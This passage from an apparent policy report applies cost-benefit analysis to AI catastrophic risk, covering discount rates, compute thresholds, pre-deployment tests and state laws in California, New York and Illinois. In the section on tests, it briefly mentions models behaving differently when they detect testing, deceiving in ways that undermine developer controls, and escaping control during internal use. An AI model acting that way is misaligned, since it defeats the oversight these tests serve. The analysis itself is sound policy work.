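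### $400 billion for a one-in-a-thousand chance

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

They then propose programmes including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They itemise costs of $319.6 billion over ten years, allow for up to $400 billion, and assume that the programmes would cut the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

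A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people would give each American at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying. The programmes would therefore cut each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation used for 2021. They date all the costs to today and all the benefits to the end of the decade, and discount at 7%:

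181,500 × $7 million / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The benefit is 1.6 times the cost. The cost would exceed the benefit if the programmes cut the risk by less than 0.062 percentage points, if the value of a statistical life were below $4.3 million, or if the discount rate were above 12%. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Counting only those people reduces the benefit to $517 billion, or 1.3 times the cost.

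The result is even closer if officials value years of life instead of lives. At $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year, the benefit is $412 billion. At $50,000, a figure that American health researchers often cite, the benefit would be about $206 billion and the package as a whole would fail. Shulman and Thornley believe that many of the individual programmes would still pass.

They chose these assumptions to be cautious. With their preferred risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. Compared with the cautious assumptions, the larger risk reduction multiplies the benefit by 5, the higher VSL by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by 1.5.

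The next table repeats the original calculation at 2%. The third row uses the transport department's current VSL.

| Cut in risk (percentage points) | VSL | Benefit at 7% | Benefit at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $7 million | $65 billion | $104 billion |
| 0.1 | $7 million | $646 billion | $1,042 billion |
| 0.1 | $14.2 million | $1,310 billion | $2,114 billion |
| 0.5 | $7 million | $3,229 billion | $5,211 billion |

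Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% multiplies the benefit by 1.6, a smaller increase than updating the VSL produces. At a cost of $400 billion, the programmes fail a cost-benefit test at both rates in the first row and pass at both rates in the other rows.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley can defend the pandemic spending without forecasting anything unprecedented. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has happened about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic programmes cost.

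No similar record supports the AI spending, but it needs to achieve much less to break even. On the same assumptions, spending $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000 at a 7% discount rate, or 1 in 104,000 at 2%.

### Jones's estimate for AI alone

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a far larger figure. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, that amounts to 5–10% of GDP a year, before accounting for how effective the spending is.

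Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits the comparison is limited, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that Covid-19 caused identifiable deaths and the costs of responding were fairly clear, while the benefits of spending on AI safety are much less clear.

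In his baseline, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and that no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. He also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, or 0.25 percentage points. He discounts at about 1% a year and gives later generations no weight. The table shows the yearly spending that is optimal in his model over the decade. The 7% row uses his formula with a 7% discount rate instead.

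| Assumption changed | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% / 2% | 8.3 / 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% / 80% of the risk | 5.9 / 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% / 80% of the removable risk | 7.2 / 12.5 |
| VSL is $5 million / $15 million | 8.3 / 20.2 |
| Discount rate is 7% | 9.6 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Raising the discount rate from 1% to 7% lowers the recommended spending slightly less than halving the risk does. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. These results come from the March 2025 version. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

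The percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of income every year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about 0.4 years' income at his VSL. The formula appears to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

If the formula included the cost of all ten years of spending, the first dollar spent in the baseline would bring 42 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend would be zero. Spending would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded about 2.4% at Jones's discount rate, 2.6% at 2%, or 4.2% at 7%. The risk would have to be 10% to justify the original 15.8%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Many of their estimates would therefore still justify very large spending.

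The correction leaves the argument from the VSL intact, but makes the effectiveness of the spending much more important. Shulman and Thornley assume that a dollar buys about 20 times as much risk reduction as Jones assumes for the first dollars spent, although their spending also covers protection against pandemics and nuclear war. If their programmes were only as effective as Jones assumes, the benefit would be about $32 billion at a 7% discount rate and $52 billion at 2%, both far below the cost.

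### Does the value of a statistical life apply to mass death?

Researchers estimate the VSL by asking people what they would pay to avoid a small risk of death, often around 1 in 10,000 a year, or by observing how much extra employers pay for work that carries such a risk. Shulman and Thornley's programmes would cut each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800 over a decade, or about 1 in 18,000 a year, which is close to the risks used in those estimates. The programmes would cost about $1,200 per person, which most households could afford.

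Jones extends the VSL to larger risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death may be unable to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk, so multiplying the VSL by the risk probably overstates what people would pay for large reductions.

People might also pay more to avoid a catastrophe than to avoid an equal risk of dying in an accident, because the catastrophe would also kill everyone they love. A worker who takes a dangerous job can expect her family to outlive her. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual. Shulman and Thornley suggest using a higher VSL for nuclear winter and engineered pandemics because these would be especially unpleasant ways to die. British and American officials have recommended a higher VSL for cancer.

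But a premium for the deaths of a person's relatives can easily count the same loss twice, because the calculation already values their lives separately. The premium should cover only what she would pay to protect them beyond what they would pay to protect themselves. Nobody has good evidence on how large that amount is. For small cuts in risk, the ordinary VSL is a reasonable starting point, and an appraiser could also show the result at half and double that value.

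### Guesses, averages and borders

The probabilities come from judgement rather than data. To defend their figure of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They suggest that their programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. This explains what the figure means but gives little reason to believe it. If the true risk over the decade were only 0.1%, the programmes would have to eliminate it to achieve this reduction.

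Surveys do not settle the matter. Lashkari points out that people's answers about small probabilities are prone to several biases, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that machine-learning researchers in an earlier survey gave very different answers when the wording changed slightly. An article in Lawfare argues that regulators have often had to deal with uncertain risks, in reply to some commentators who conclude that policymakers should ignore catastrophic AI risks because they are so uncertain. But that history does not make a figure of 0.1 percentage points more likely than one of 0.01.

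A package whose benefits exceed its costs on average can also include wasteful spending. Suppose the first $100 billion of the $400 billion achieved nine-tenths of the reduction in risk. At a 7% discount rate, that share would be worth $581 billion, and the other $300 billion would buy only $65 billion of benefits. The whole package would pass a cost-benefit test, but a government should fund only the first part. Shulman and Thornley expect the best programmes in their package to do better than the average, so others must do worse. Officials should therefore appraise each programme separately where they can.

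Leaving out foreign lives weakens the case. Cutting the risk of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives on average, and fewer than 4% of them are American. By the same method, a country of 69 million people, roughly the population of Britain, would gain only $135 billion, so it would refuse to pay for the programmes on its own. Every country could therefore reject a programme that was worthwhile for all of them together. Shulman and Thornley propose sharing the cost, and give the example of a $1 trillion measure that would be too expensive for the United States but a good investment for a coalition.

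### The cost-benefit case against AI regulation

Regulating AI might prevent people from having something they badly want, whereas spending on vaccines rarely does, apart from what the money could have bought. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes the legal scholar John McGinnis's argument that there is "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now. He considers AI's benefits certain and substantial, whereas experts disagree about whether the danger exists. He would wait until regulators know more. Castro and McLaughlin also warn that precautionary rules would slow innovation, growth and social progress.

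A rule that delays AI could forgo large benefits. Suppose AI will raise American incomes by 10% and a rule delays this by six months. With GDP at about $28 trillion, the delay costs $1.4 trillion. If the catastrophe would come at about the same time as the lost income, the rule has to cut the catastrophe's probability by 0.11 percentage points to break even at a VSL of $7 million. The discount rate doesn't change this threshold, because it reduces the costs and benefits equally.

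Delay could also lead to deaths. In one case in Jones's earlier work, AI halves the death rate. If about 1% of Americans die each year, that would save 1.65 million lives a year, and a 40-day delay would lose as many lives as cutting catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points would save. Most people who die in a normal year are old, so the break-even delay would be longer if officials counted years of life. But the objection to delay is stronger if only people alive today count, because later generations would get the new medicines either way, while people who die during the delay would not.

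This argument is serious against long delays but much weaker against short ones. If a test holds back one model for two weeks, people can keep using older models, so the test does not postpone every benefit of AI by two weeks. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how the technology develops, so an appraiser should estimate the benefits lost under each rule instead of assuming they are zero or overwhelming.

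McGinnis's contrast between certain benefits and speculative harms is also too simple, because nobody knows how much the next model will raise incomes either. Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if that evidence is likely to arrive before the harm.

Druzin and colleagues reply with the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" of Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has otherwise criticised precautionary regulation. It supports a large margin of safety when people face a potentially catastrophic risk and cannot assign probabilities to it, with regulators choosing the cheapest way to achieve that margin. The principle justifies acting before the evidence is conclusive, but it does not specify how large the margin should be, so it cannot show that any particular delay would do more good than harm.

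### What happens to the dispute over the discount rate

People alive today have little personal stake in a catastrophe a century from now. If everyone lived to 80 and ages were evenly spread, people alive today would account for 77% of the years of life lost in a catastrophe in year 10 (close to Shulman and Thornley's 80%), 39% in year 30, 14% in year 50 and none in year 80.

Suppose a $400 billion programme cuts the probability of a catastrophe in a particular year by 0.1 percentage points, with the value of a statistical life (VSL) held at $7 million. The table shows when the programme would pass a cost-benefit test.

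| Who counts | Passes at both 2% and 7% | Passes only at 2% | Fails at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every American alive when the catastrophe comes | Up to year 17 | Years 18 to 58 | After year 58 |
| Only Americans alive today | Up to year 12 | Years 13 to 23 | After year 23 |

If only people alive today are counted, the period in which the discount rate decides the result shrinks from 41 years to 11. This restriction also weakens the main ethical objection to pure time preference, because someone who prefers money now to safety in 20 years is making a choice about her own life.

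The drawback of counting only people alive today is that the government would have almost no reason to prevent distant catastrophes. A child born next year would not count, although she would be only 29 if a catastrophe came 30 years from now.

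## What do compute thresholds and pre-deployment tests cost, and how long do their benefits last?

Governments have begun to regulate frontier AI without good estimates of what their rules cost or how much those rules reduce the probability of a catastrophe. The cost estimates they have published are low, but cover only some of a rule's possible costs.

### The rules so far

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

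California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times higher and impose the heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

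New York's governor objected that her state's original bill imposed duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then rewrote it to resemble California's. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of California's text and adds a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe.

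| Law | Threshold | When it applies | Distinctive duty | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Since August 2025 | Test the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | 10^26 | Since January 2026 | Publish a risk framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 10^26 | From January 2027 | File a disclosure statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million |
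| Illinois | 10^26 | From January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Hire an independent auditor every year | $1 million, then $3 million |

Congress had not passed a similar law when Illinois acted in July 2026. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of an effort by states to build a national framework themselves. The federal government may try to stop them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), President Trump ordered agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

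### What the official estimates leave out

Under the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, companies would have had to report every quarter and answer the department's questions within 30 days, including questions about the results of safety tests. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) estimated that this would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. The department thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. If 15 did, each would spend about 333 hours a year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the 5,000 hours would cost $1 million a year. President Trump has since revoked the executive order that the proposal was meant to carry out.

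The 5,000 hours cover paperwork. The department did not estimate the cost of running the tests, of delaying a model or of moving work elsewhere. It also did not quantify the risk of someone stealing the reports, although it called their contents extremely sensitive.

California's estimate covers government spending and gives no figure for what developers would spend. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) estimated that the state justice department would spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards on eight staff and outside consultants. It added $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster, which has little to do with the cost of safety rules. The $2 million figure is doubtful because it includes the cost of handling incident reports, a job the final law gave to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

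The European Commission's cost estimates predate the AI Act's compute threshold, so they can't tell us what it costs to test a frontier model.

Supporters of the Californian bill argued that it required little beyond what large developers already did voluntarily, and the legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks. If the supporters were right, the law costs little, but its benefits would come only from developers who would otherwise have tested less, including any who would later have stopped testing to keep up with a competitor.

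Audits are more likely to add real costs because, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, neither California nor New York requires them. An earlier version of California's bill did, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have delayed the requirement until 2030 to give enough AI auditors time to set up. Illinois will require audits from 2028. If qualified auditors are still scarce then, developers may pay high fees for shallow checks.

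### Why lost revenue is a poor measure of delay

A developer that holds back a model for a month can calculate its lost revenue, but that figure can be far higher or lower than the loss to society.

Suppose customers would have paid $100 million to use the new model for that month, but would have valued that use at $250 million. Running it would have required $40 million worth of electricity, chips and staff time, which can be used elsewhere during the delay. The new model would therefore have produced a net gain of $210 million. If customers switch to an older model or a competitor's, for a net gain of $190 million, the delay costs society only $20 million. The developer may still lose the whole $100 million in revenue, most of it to a rival. If no substitute exists, society loses $210 million, more than twice the lost revenue.

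A fall in the developer's share price is no better a measure. The price falls because investors expect lower profits, so an official who added the fall to the lost profits would count the same loss twice.

The length of the delay also matters less than whether it pushes back later models. If the developer's next model still arrives on time, users lose one month of one model's advantage. If every later model is also a month late, users stay a month behind for years, and the cost becomes closer in kind to the $1.4 trillion estimate for a six-month delay to all of AI's benefits. An appraiser should therefore ask whether a test occupies people and chips that the developer needs for its next model. These costs mostly arrive soon after the rule takes effect, so the discount rate has little effect on them unless the delays continue for decades.

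### Where the work might go

Developers could also respond to a rule by moving, but leaving Illinois would not achieve much, because the state laws do not depend only on where a company has its offices. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains that New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state. To avoid the law, a developer would have to give up its customers there. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

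If a developer did move from Chicago to Dallas, Illinois would lose jobs and Texas would gain them, and a national appraisal would count only the cost of the disruption. But if it moved abroad, the profits and taxes that left the country would count as a loss under OMB's guidance, which focuses on US citizens, even if people elsewhere gained almost as much.

The rule's benefit also shrinks when work moves abroad. Suppose tests lower the risk from American models by 0.1 percentage points, but work that moves abroad raises the risk from foreign models by 0.03 points. The rule then lowers the total risk by only 0.07 points, and Americans bear the remaining risk whether the models are American or foreign.

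Work can shift to companies below the threshold without leaving the country. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected that Commerce's threshold might miss high-performing models while burdening open-source projects.

### From a test to an avoided catastrophe

A test prevents a catastrophe only if several things happen in turn. An appraiser can estimate the reduction in risk as

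reduction in risk = p × s × d × a × n

Here p is the probability that a dangerous model would cause the catastrophe without the rule, and s is the probability that this model is tested. Next, d is the probability that the test detects the danger, a is the probability that the developer then stops or changes the release, and n is the probability that no other model causes the same harm. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

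The hypothetical $50 million rule cuts the risk of an accident from 2% to 1%. For a test to do that, s, d, a and n would each have to be about 84% if they were all equal. With less generous guesses of 90%, 60%, 80% and 50%, the risk falls by only 0.43 percentage points. If there were also a 70% chance that the developer would have run the same test anyway, the law would reduce the risk by only 0.13 points.

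California's law requires developers to publish their assessments of a model before or when they make it available to outsiders. A model can do harm earlier, for example if someone steals it or if it escapes its developer's control during internal use. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, usually every three months, but a model could become dangerous between summaries. The compute threshold counts later fine-tuning but not the computation used to run the finished model, even though using more computation at that stage can also make a model more capable.

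The benefit of a pre-deployment test depends on whether it detects the danger. Testers can miss a capability because they did not look for it, or because their way of drawing it out was less effective than one a user finds later. A model might also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. California's law treats deception by a model as a reportable incident if it undermines the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

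False alarms delay releases, so a more sensitive test is not always better. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and a test flags 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 60 dangerous models and 495 safe ones, so 89% of its alarms would be false. The test could still be worthwhile if a second test resolved most false alarms in a few days, but it would be much harder to justify if every alarm delayed a release by six months.

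The benefit of a test depends partly on whether the developer acts on the result. California's law does not itself forbid the release of a model that fails a test. It requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but a developer may change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Under the EU's law, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

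Competition may weaken a developer's response further. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to release the first artificial general intelligence. Suppose being first is worth 5, and whoever releases first creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each rival loses 100. Releasing first has an expected value of −5. If the other rival will release anyway, waiting has an expected value of −10, so releasing is better by 5. Raising the loss to 1,000 lowers both values equally and leaves the difference at 5, so fear of the catastrophe doesn't slow either rival.

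The result depends on the assumption that waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. A rule that restrained both rivals would change that, because neither would have to assume that the other was about to release a system. Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the two sides choose before the race begins and can cooperate stably if they would lose more from a catastrophe than they would gain by being first. Tan proposes sharing the winner's prize or making whoever releases an unsafe system liable for both sides' losses. California's maximum fine is a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that its law treats as catastrophic, though injured people might also be able to sue.

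The benefit of blocking a model depends partly on whether another model could do the same harm. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model. If a test blocks one and an equally capable, unprotected model appears six months later, the test has delayed the criminal's access by six months. If the chance of a disastrous attack is 1% per year while such a model is available, that delay reduces the risk by half a percentage point. The benefit is greater if software companies use the time to fix the weaknesses that the test revealed. By contrast, stopping a model that might escape human control removes the danger that it would have added, even if a competitor soon releases an equally capable but safer model.

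### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the computation required falls by a factor of k each year, a capability that takes C operations today will slip below a threshold of T operations after

log(C/T) / log(k) years

The table shows how long this takes at two assumed rates of progress.

| Operations needed today | Below 10^26 if the need falls threefold a year | Below 10^26 if it falls sixfold | Below 10^25 if it falls threefold | Below 10^25 if it falls sixfold |
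|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^27 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10^28 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

The newest models may still exceed the threshold, because leading developers can keep using more computation. But while a developer that needs 10^27 operations today must assess its model, at threefold progress a smaller company could build an equally dangerous one just over two years later without having to assess it. California's legislature foresaw this problem, finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need another law.

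The early tests still have value at that point because they may have revealed the danger two years in advance, giving governments and other companies time to prepare for models that nobody is required to test.

A fixed threshold can also become more expensive as it ages. When the Commerce Department proposed its rule in 2024, it thought that all or virtually all models in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. As chips get cheaper, more companies will cross that threshold, some with models no longer close to the frontier.

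To keep covering the same capabilities at threefold annual progress, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to about 4 × 10^23 within five years, which could bring in many small developers with harmless models. A narrower rule might work better. For example, Commerce planned a separate survey with a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which might become seriously dangerous with less computation.

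### Why the decay belongs in the benefits

An official might mistakenly raise the discount rate to account for a threshold that becomes less effective over time. Suppose a rule costs $5 million a year for ten years and prevents $10 million of expected harm in each of the first two years, then only $4 million a year once trailing developers can avoid the threshold. At a 3% discount rate, the present value of the costs is $42.7 million and that of the benefits is $45.6 million, so the rule narrowly passes a cost-benefit test.

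If the official instead assumes benefits of $10 million every year and raises the discount rate, the rule appears to be worth twice its cost however high the rate, because a higher rate shrinks costs and benefits by the same proportion. If she adds 20 percentage points to the rate for benefits alone, they fall to $38 million and the rule fails the cost-benefit test. Some rate would give the right total, but she could find it only by working out the yearly benefits first.

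Repeal ends a rule's costs as well as its benefits, so an official could reasonably add a constant yearly chance of repeal to the discount rate for both. Federal opposition makes the repeal of state AI laws a real possibility, although the chance probably varies from year to year.

Estimating the benefits year by year also shows how much updating the threshold would be worth. In the example, a revision after two years that restored the full $10 million would add benefits worth $40 million today at a 3% discount rate, or $31 million at 7%, before any extra compliance costs. The European Commission can revise the AI Act's threshold itself and can designate individual models that fall below it. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

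## How much does the verdict on an AI rule change with the rate?

A worked example can show how much the discount rate matters when an official must also estimate a probability, a date and the cost of delay. None of its figures is a forecast. Suppose a law requires developers to test every frontier model before release. Testing the models released in one year costs developers $1 billion, which they pay immediately. Without the tests, one of those models might cause a disaster that kills 1 million Americans.

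### The break-even probability

At the US Department of Transportation's current VSL of $14.2 million, 1 million deaths are a loss of $14.2 trillion. For an immediate disaster, the tests break even if they cut its probability by 0.0070 percentage points, or 1 in 14,200 ($1 billion divided by $14.2 trillion). For a disaster in year t, the present value of the loss is smaller, so the required cut is larger by a factor of (1 + r)^t.

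In the last two columns of the table, the VSL grows by 1.5% a year, the rate at which Freeman and Groom expect British consumption per person to grow. All figures are in percentage points.

| When the disaster would come | 2%, constant VSL | 7%, constant VSL | 2%, growing VSL | 7%, growing VSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.0070 | 0.0070 | 0.0070 | 0.0070 |
| Year 5 | 0.0078 | 0.0099 | 0.0072 | 0.0092 |
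| Year 30 | 0.013 | 0.054 | 0.0082 | 0.034 |
| Year 100 | 0.051 | 6.1 | 0.012 | 1.4 |

The choice between 2% and 7% changes the result only if the true cut in probability lies between the two break-even figures. For a disaster in year 5 with a constant VSL, that means between about 1 in 12,900 and 1 in 10,100. Nobody can estimate the effect of a safety test that precisely. The two figures differ by a factor of four for year 30 and by a factor of 120 for year 100. A growing VSL lowers the break-even figures at both rates but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If the rule qualified for the 1.5% rate that Freeman and Groom propose for social insurance, the year-30 figure with a constant VSL would fall only from 0.013 to 0.011 percentage points.

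When the harm is near, other assumptions matter more than the discount rate. With the earlier guesses of 90%, 60%, 80% and 50% for the four steps from a test to an avoided catastrophe, the tests remove about 22% of the original risk. For a catastrophe in year 5, they break even at a 2% discount rate if its original probability is at least 0.036%. If there is a 70% chance that developers would have run the same tests without the law, that break-even probability rises by a factor of 3.3, to 0.12%. Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% increases it by a factor of only 1.3.

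It is also hard to see how a test of this year's models could prevent a disaster in year 100, long after those models are obsolete, unless an early failure could cause a lasting loss of control or later models could inherit a hidden flaw. An official who relies on the bottom row of the table should explain which of these she has in mind. Most of the harm that a pre-deployment test could plausibly prevent would come within a few years of release, when the discount rate has little effect.

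### A threshold that loses half its effect every two years

Suppose a fixed compute threshold triggers tests that cost $1 billion a year for ten years. In the first year the tests cut the probability of the disaster by some amount, and that effect halves every two years as dangerous models come to need less computation. Over the decade, the total cost is ten times the first year's, but the total effect is only 3.3 times as large. The next table shows how large the first year's cut has to be, in percentage points, with a constant VSL.

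| Time between a test and the disaster it might prevent | 2% | 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a year | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 5 years | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| 30 years | 0.037 | 0.14 |
| 100 years | 0.15 | 16 |

If the harm is near, the loss of effect almost triples the cut that the first year's tests must achieve, from 0.0070 to about 0.02. The discount rate changes the figure by about a tenth. Unexpectedly, the threshold looks slightly better at 7% than at 2%. Most of its benefits come early while its costs continue for the whole decade, so a higher rate shrinks the costs more than the benefits.

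The official can also do better than accepting or rejecting the rule for all ten years. If the cut is 0.02 percentage points in the first year, it falls below 0.0070 after about three years, and from then on each year's tests cost more than they are worth. She should recommend that lawmakers update or repeal the threshold at that point. She doesn't need a discount rate to work this out, because the costs and benefits of each year's tests come in the same year.

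### Discounting what the rule costs

People who want strict regulation of AI often favour a low discount rate because it gives more weight to distant catastrophes, but it also gives more weight to any distant benefits of AI that regulation prevents.

A short delay hardly raises this problem. Suppose the tests hold back each year's models by a month, at a cost to users of $4 billion. The total cost rises from $1 billion to $5 billion, and every break-even figure in the first table becomes five times higher. For a disaster in year 5, the figure is then 0.039 percentage points at 2% and 0.049 at 7%, so the delay affects it far more than the rate does. A rule that postponed all of AI's benefits by six months, at the cost of $1.4 trillion estimated earlier, would have to cut the probability of an immediate disaster of this size by almost 10 percentage points to break even.

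The cost of a longer delay depends on what happens to the benefits afterwards. If a new use of AI is worth $10 billion a year forever, starting a year late loses one year's benefit, which is $10 billion at any discount rate. If the benefits would instead have grown by 1% a year, and the delay pushes the whole path back by a year, the benefit in every later year is also slightly smaller. The loss is then $20 billion at a 2% discount rate and $11.7 billion at 7%.

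If a ban prevents the same use permanently, society loses $10 billion every year. With the first loss a year from now, the present value of these losses is $500 billion at 2% and $143 billion at 7%. The table shows how many percentage points the ban would have to take off the probability of the disaster.

| When the disaster would come | 2% | 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Year 30 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
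| Year 100 | 26 | More than 100 |

For a disaster in year 5, the ban is easier to justify at 7% than at 2%. A ban that cut the probability of disaster by 2 percentage points would pass at 7% and fail at 2%. The two rates give the same answer for a disaster in about year 26, and the lower rate favours the ban only if the disaster comes later than that. A low rate gives more weight to whichever comes later, the costs or the benefits, and for a permanent restriction that may well be the costs.

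A very low rate can also lead a government to put off safety measures. Winter and colleagues, who proposed a zero rate for irreversible harms, acknowledge this point and attribute it to Sunstein and the legal scholar Arden Rowell. Suppose the government can invest its safety budget at 3%, and a life saved next year counts as much as a life saved now. Unless the danger is near, the government could save more lives by waiting a year, and next year it could use the same argument to wait again.

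### A year's delay against a permanent loss

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), the best-known comparison between delay and permanent loss, does not use discounting. Bostrom considered how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Assuming 10 trillion stars with 10 billion people around each, he calculated that every second of delay loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

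Bostrom, a philosopher, concluded that safety matters much more than speed for anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, but we could delay settling them by only years or decades. Extinction would lose everything, so reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a future lasting a billion years.

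A small rate of pure time preference (δ) changes this figure greatly. If a delay of D years pushes the whole future back by D years, it reduces the future's value by a fraction 1 − e^(−δD), which is roughly δD for short delays. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about 1%/δ.

| Pure time preference (δ) | Longest delay worth accepting for a one-point cut in extinction risk | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
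|---|---|---|
| Zero, with a future of a billion years | 10 million years | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 2 years | 1 in 200 |
| 1.5% | 8 months | 1 in 67 |

A constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes would have the same effect as δ. The calculation also assumes that life during the delay is worth almost nothing compared with life afterwards. This is reasonable when comparing one planet with a supercluster, but it exaggerates the loss from delaying one AI model while people continue to use older ones.

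With some discounting, safety therefore still takes priority, as Bostrom argued, but his 10-million-year figure no longer holds. At a δ of 0.5%, a one-year pause in all progress would have to cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point to be justified. Some people think a pause could achieve that and others think it absurdly optimistic, so they would have to argue about the evidence. With no discounting, a cut of one in a billion would be enough, and almost nobody could show that a pause would fail to achieve it.

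Speed matters more if only people alive now count. Bostrom estimated that extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of them, a loss he compared in scale to poverty and disease. He thought they might also have some chance of living long enough to benefit from radical life extension, which some would lose if the technology were delayed. If 1% of people die each year and a new technology would have let all of them live on, postponing it by a year would lose about as many of those long lives as a 1% risk of extinction.

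### Testing as a way to buy information

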